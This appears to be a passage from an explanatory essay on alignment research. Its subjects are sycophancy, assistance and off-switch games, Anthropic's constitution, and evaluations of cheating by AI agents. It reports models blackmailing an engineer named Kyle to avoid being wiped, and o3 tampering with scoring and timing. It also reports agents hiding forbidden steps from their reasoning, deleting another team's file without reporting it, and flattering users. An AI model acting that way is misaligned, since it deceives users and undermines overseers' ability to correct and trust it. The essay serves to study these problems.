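Raters reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that, in a published set of comparisons, matching the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Researchers call the resulting flattery sycophancy. A related problem arises when raters can't easily check an answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers to hard questions. After training on human feedback, the model wasn't right more often, but people accepted its wrong answers considerably more often.

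OpenAI ran into the problem on a large scale with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, released on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone for stopping their medication, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the clicks, but they came from the users themselves, so the problem wasn't that strangers were judging on their behalf.

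In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model, those who got flattering answers became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the version that left users less willing to repair their relationships. The experiments measured intentions shortly after the conversation, so they don't show how often relationships suffered.

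In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) had more than 3,000 people discuss political topics with chatbots. After short conversations with a flattering chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. They also tended to see the flattering chatbot as unbiased and one that disagreed with them as biased, so asking users whether a system is flattering them wouldn't be a reliable check.

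An obvious remedy is to ask people for their ratings later. If a shop's chatbot wrongly says a television has some feature, the customer will be pleased until the television arrives. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) showed raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they rated it. The resulting models were better at helping customers get what they wanted than models trained on immediate ratings. This method requires simulating the consequences, which is much easier for advice about a television than for advice about a marriage or a restaurant. A later rating is also still an opinion, and someone who followed bad advice may have reasons to defend it.

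### Leaving the goal uncertain

A model trained this way pursues a score that developers fixed before it met the user. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a machine that never receives a fixed goal at all. They describe a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a person and a robot:

- The person and the robot get the same reward, which depends on what the person wants.
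- The person knows what she wants.
- The robot doesn't know. It starts with a probability for each possibility and updates these as it watches the person act.

The robot chooses whatever gives the highest reward on average across the possibilities. Since its reward is the person's reward, information about what she wants can help it get a higher reward. Suppose it has to order lunch for the woman in the café and assigns a 60 percent probability to her wanting cake. The right lunch is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth −10, and asking her a question subtracts 1 because it interrupts her.

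| What the robot does | Value if she wants cake (60%) | Value if she wants salad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders cake | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Orders salad | −10 | 10 | −2 |
| Asks, then orders what she says | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Asking is easily the best choice, although nobody programmed the robot to be polite or cautious. It would still be the best choice if the interruption reduced the value to her by anything less than 8. If the robot were 97 percent sure that she wanted cake, ordering it would be worth 9.4 on average, and the robot would order without asking.

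Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that similar arithmetic gives the robot a reason to let people stop it. Suppose the robot tells the woman it is about to order cake and lets her switch it off first. It gets 10 if she wants cake and 0 if she doesn't, for an average of 6. If it orders without giving her that chance, it averages 2. A robot with a fixed goal of ordering cake would have no such reason to let her stop it.

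For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small examples, because the assistant has to plan for every possible goal and for everything it might learn along the way. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) solved one in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The assistant had to help a player build a house without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player had in mind. Their neural network was trained to predict the player's next actions and the reward, and the assistant used those predictions to search ahead, much as AlphaZero does in Go. This assistant did better than those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or by imitation, and real people needed significantly fewer actions to finish their houses with its help.

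This is good evidence that the method can work outside toy problems. But the players had a design to follow, and nearly everything they did was an attempt to build it. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method works when people are drunk, tempted or undecided about what they want.

The method can fail badly when the robot has the wrong model of the person. Suppose a robot holding a drunk guest's keys is 90 percent sure that driving would be bad for him. In its model, people ask for something 95 percent of the time when it is good for them and 5 percent of the time when it is bad for them. When the guest demands his keys, the robot raises the probability that driving is good for him from 10 percent to 68 percent. If he demands them again and the robot treats this as fresh evidence, the probability rises to 98 percent. With a better model, in which a drunk man demands his keys 95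 percent of the time whether or not driving is good for him, his demands would leave the probability at 10 percent.

By the second shout, the first robot is no longer uncertain, so it has no reason to ask the host or let her intervene. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) describes robots of this kind that ignore an instruction to shut down because errors in their model make them wrongly confident in their own judgment. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) reports that when people make mistakes, a robot that works out what they want can serve them better than one that always obeys, but that obedience can be better when the robot's own model is wrong. Neither approach would help the guest, since an obedient robot would hand him the keys the first time he asked.

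A designer could make the robot uncertain about how people err as well as what they want. It would then consider that the guest might be drunk. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to this robot too, so somebody still has to tell it in advance which combinations of wants and errors are plausible.

### Writing the principles in ordinary words

A language model is trained on text about drunk guests, bad loans and second thoughts, so it starts with a much richer picture of how people err than any robot in these games. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, its family of models, that relies on this knowledge. The long document describes in ordinary English the character and conduct Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. A few of its rules are absolute, such as never helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, but most of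 it gives reasons and leaves the decision to the model.

Under the constitution, Claude should consider what users want at the moment, their deeper aims, the unstated standards an answer should meet, their right to make decisions about their own lives, and their wellbeing. Considering their wellbeing includes giving weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude should avoid flattery and shouldn't encourage people to depend on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn programming, while someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution also treats paternalism and moralising as disrespectful.

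Claude's constitution refers Claude to "humanity's accumulated wisdom about what it is to be a positive presence" in someone's life rather than defining wellbeing, and it generally uses words such as "good" and "wise" in their normal sense. It gives no weights for cases in which a user's wishes and wellbeing conflict, and the checklist in the Mental Capacity Act likewise gives no weights.

A model can also memorise a document like this without following it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to make Claude's behaviour match the text. The researchers used fictional dilemmas that tempt a model working as a company's agent to do something seriously wrong. In one, the model learns from emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Models that blackmailed him often noted in their reasoning that this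 could be considered blackmail. They went ahead because being wiped would stop them from pursuing their assigned goal of serving American interests.

Kutasov and colleagues think this happened mainly because Claude's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chats in which it had no tools. In the new setting, the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems often do in fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario was not named Claude, which fits this explanation.

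They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
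| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly bad, since every example showed the behaviour the tests measured. Choosing examples by their scores from Anthropic's reward model worked even worse. Those scores were apparently a poor measure of how an agent should behave, which is another weakness of training on ratings.

The advice in the last row needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the row above it, even though the model was advising someone else and had no tools. Much of the benefit came from the last step of preparing the examples, when Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader conduct test. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released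 model, on scenarios resembling the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent, though neither focused on blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

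Reasons may work better than examples because a refusal without a stated reason fits many rules. A model that sees an AI decline to blackmail Kyle could learn to care about people's privacy, to obey managers, or to be careful with anything that looks like a test. This is the same problem as the woman's lunches, except that here the developer supplies the behaviour and the model draws conclusions from it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical training on how to behave could adopt different values, depending on which written account of their intended character they had studied beforehand.

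Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, on realistic chat and agent tests, training a model on documents about aligned AI gave results that were not substantially different from training it on documents about misaligned AI. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's results, because the documents and models were different, but it shows that training on documents about good conduct is sometimes not enough. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic than his Anthropic colleagues had been seven months earlier. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey studies the inner workings of these models, but his judgement is a general one, and he doesn't specify which kinds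 of training are worst.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why the documents work, that they experimented mostly on smaller and older models, and that their tests cover a finite number of situations. They also don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. One of their results suggests that a model can learn the constitution partly as a set of facts about somebody else. When they asked models what Claude believes and then what "you" believe, the answers differed, and they still did for Claude Opus 4.5.

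### Knowing better and doing otherwise

Several groups have tried to measure the gap between models' knowledge or statements and their behavior. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten language models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. They also turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into multiple-choice questions whose options each expressed a different value. The correlation between the values they declared in the questionnaire and the values their choices expressed was only 0.41 for people and 0.32 for the models.

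The results don't support the title's suggestion that models know what is right and fail to do it. The models' average answers correlated with people's at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the Reddit questions. Since people and models agree so closely on each measure, the gap between the two measures probably has a lot to do with the measures themselves. For example, a person who loves adventure may still think that a stranger with debts should save. Also, nobody in the study had to act on a choice.

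Huang and colleagues also told four models to choose the option that best fitted a given value, and the models chose correctly 88.7 percent of the time on average. When told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value, the models were less accurate, with a drop of 3.9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to a reluctance to play the role. The drop could also reflect good judgement, because somebody who values achievement above all doesn't choose it every time.

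*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 394 simulated environments, using jobs that brought two values into conflict without mentioning the conflict. The same model often had different priorities when working as an agent than when answering multiple-choice questions about the same situations. The software that connected the model to its tools also affected its priorities. So a model's answers to a questionnaire are poor evidence of what it will do with a user's files. But both values in each job are respectable, so choosing either one doesn't show that a model is ignoring what it believes is best.

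Cheating is a better test, because a model that cheats usually gives its user something the user clearly didn't want. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that recent models were reward hacking in its evaluations. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a faster program. It found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it as its own result, and interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times, after it had cheated, whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. On one task, it still cheated in most attempts even when instructed not to.

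This rules out the simplest explanation, that o3 couldn't tell what the user wanted. It doesn't show that o3 was thinking about the user's wishes while it cheated. People, too, can recognise a mistake when asked about it without having considered it at the time. METR also found that o3 cheated in about 30 percent of runs on a set of research tasks where it could see how the scoring worked, compared with 0.7 percent on a larger set where it generally couldn't. This difference is consistent with training having rewarded o3 for high scores, however it got them. It is also consistent with a model that rarely looks for ways to cheat but uses one it can easily see.

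*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it tested on hacking exercises sometimes broke the rules, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise. The models often didn't mention the forbidden step in their reasoning. In some cases, a model considered whether the step would be cheating and then took it. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and carried them out anyway, whereas Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own exceptions as acceptable.

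The second pattern is harder to interpret. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone. So in some of these cases, unlike o3's, the problem may be that the model didn't understand what people wanted.

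AI agents vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

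Recognizing that people dislike losing files they are using takes little insight into human interests. Gemini 3.8 Flash could presumably have stated this if asked, so a difference in understanding is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Google's models also differ widely from each other, with 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In its hacking exercises, AISI found that more capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others, and it attributes much of the variation to how developers trained the models.

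A low rate is good for users, but we can infer little from it about why a model behaves well. GPT-6.2 Astra might give weight to what the user is trying to achieve, or OpenAI might have trained it specifically against this kind of shortcut. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them, but they can train on similar ones. A model trained that way can do very well on a test and still misbehave elsewhere, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

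An agent's teammates also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94 percent cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among agents that had seen nothing.

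These agents seem to have behaved more like a new employee picking up how things are done in the office. If they had a strong and constant drive to score well by any means, they should have cheated just as much alone. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which a sensible new employee wouldn't do. They may have been imitating whatever was in front of them, or the example may have shown them a trick they hadn't thought of.

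A model that cheats and then admits that the user wouldn't have wanted it could be like the woman who wishes she had taken the salad, or like the thief who sees that the guest is drunk. Its behaviour can't show which, just as the woman's lunches couldn't, but researchers can also look at what happens inside a model while it decides. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now works on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. This work has become more urgent because one of the company's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who find a suspicious pattern still have to decide what it represents, which was the difficulty with Alice's poker hand. Unlike someone studying Alice, though, they can change the pattern, run the same situation again and see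 whether the model still cheats.
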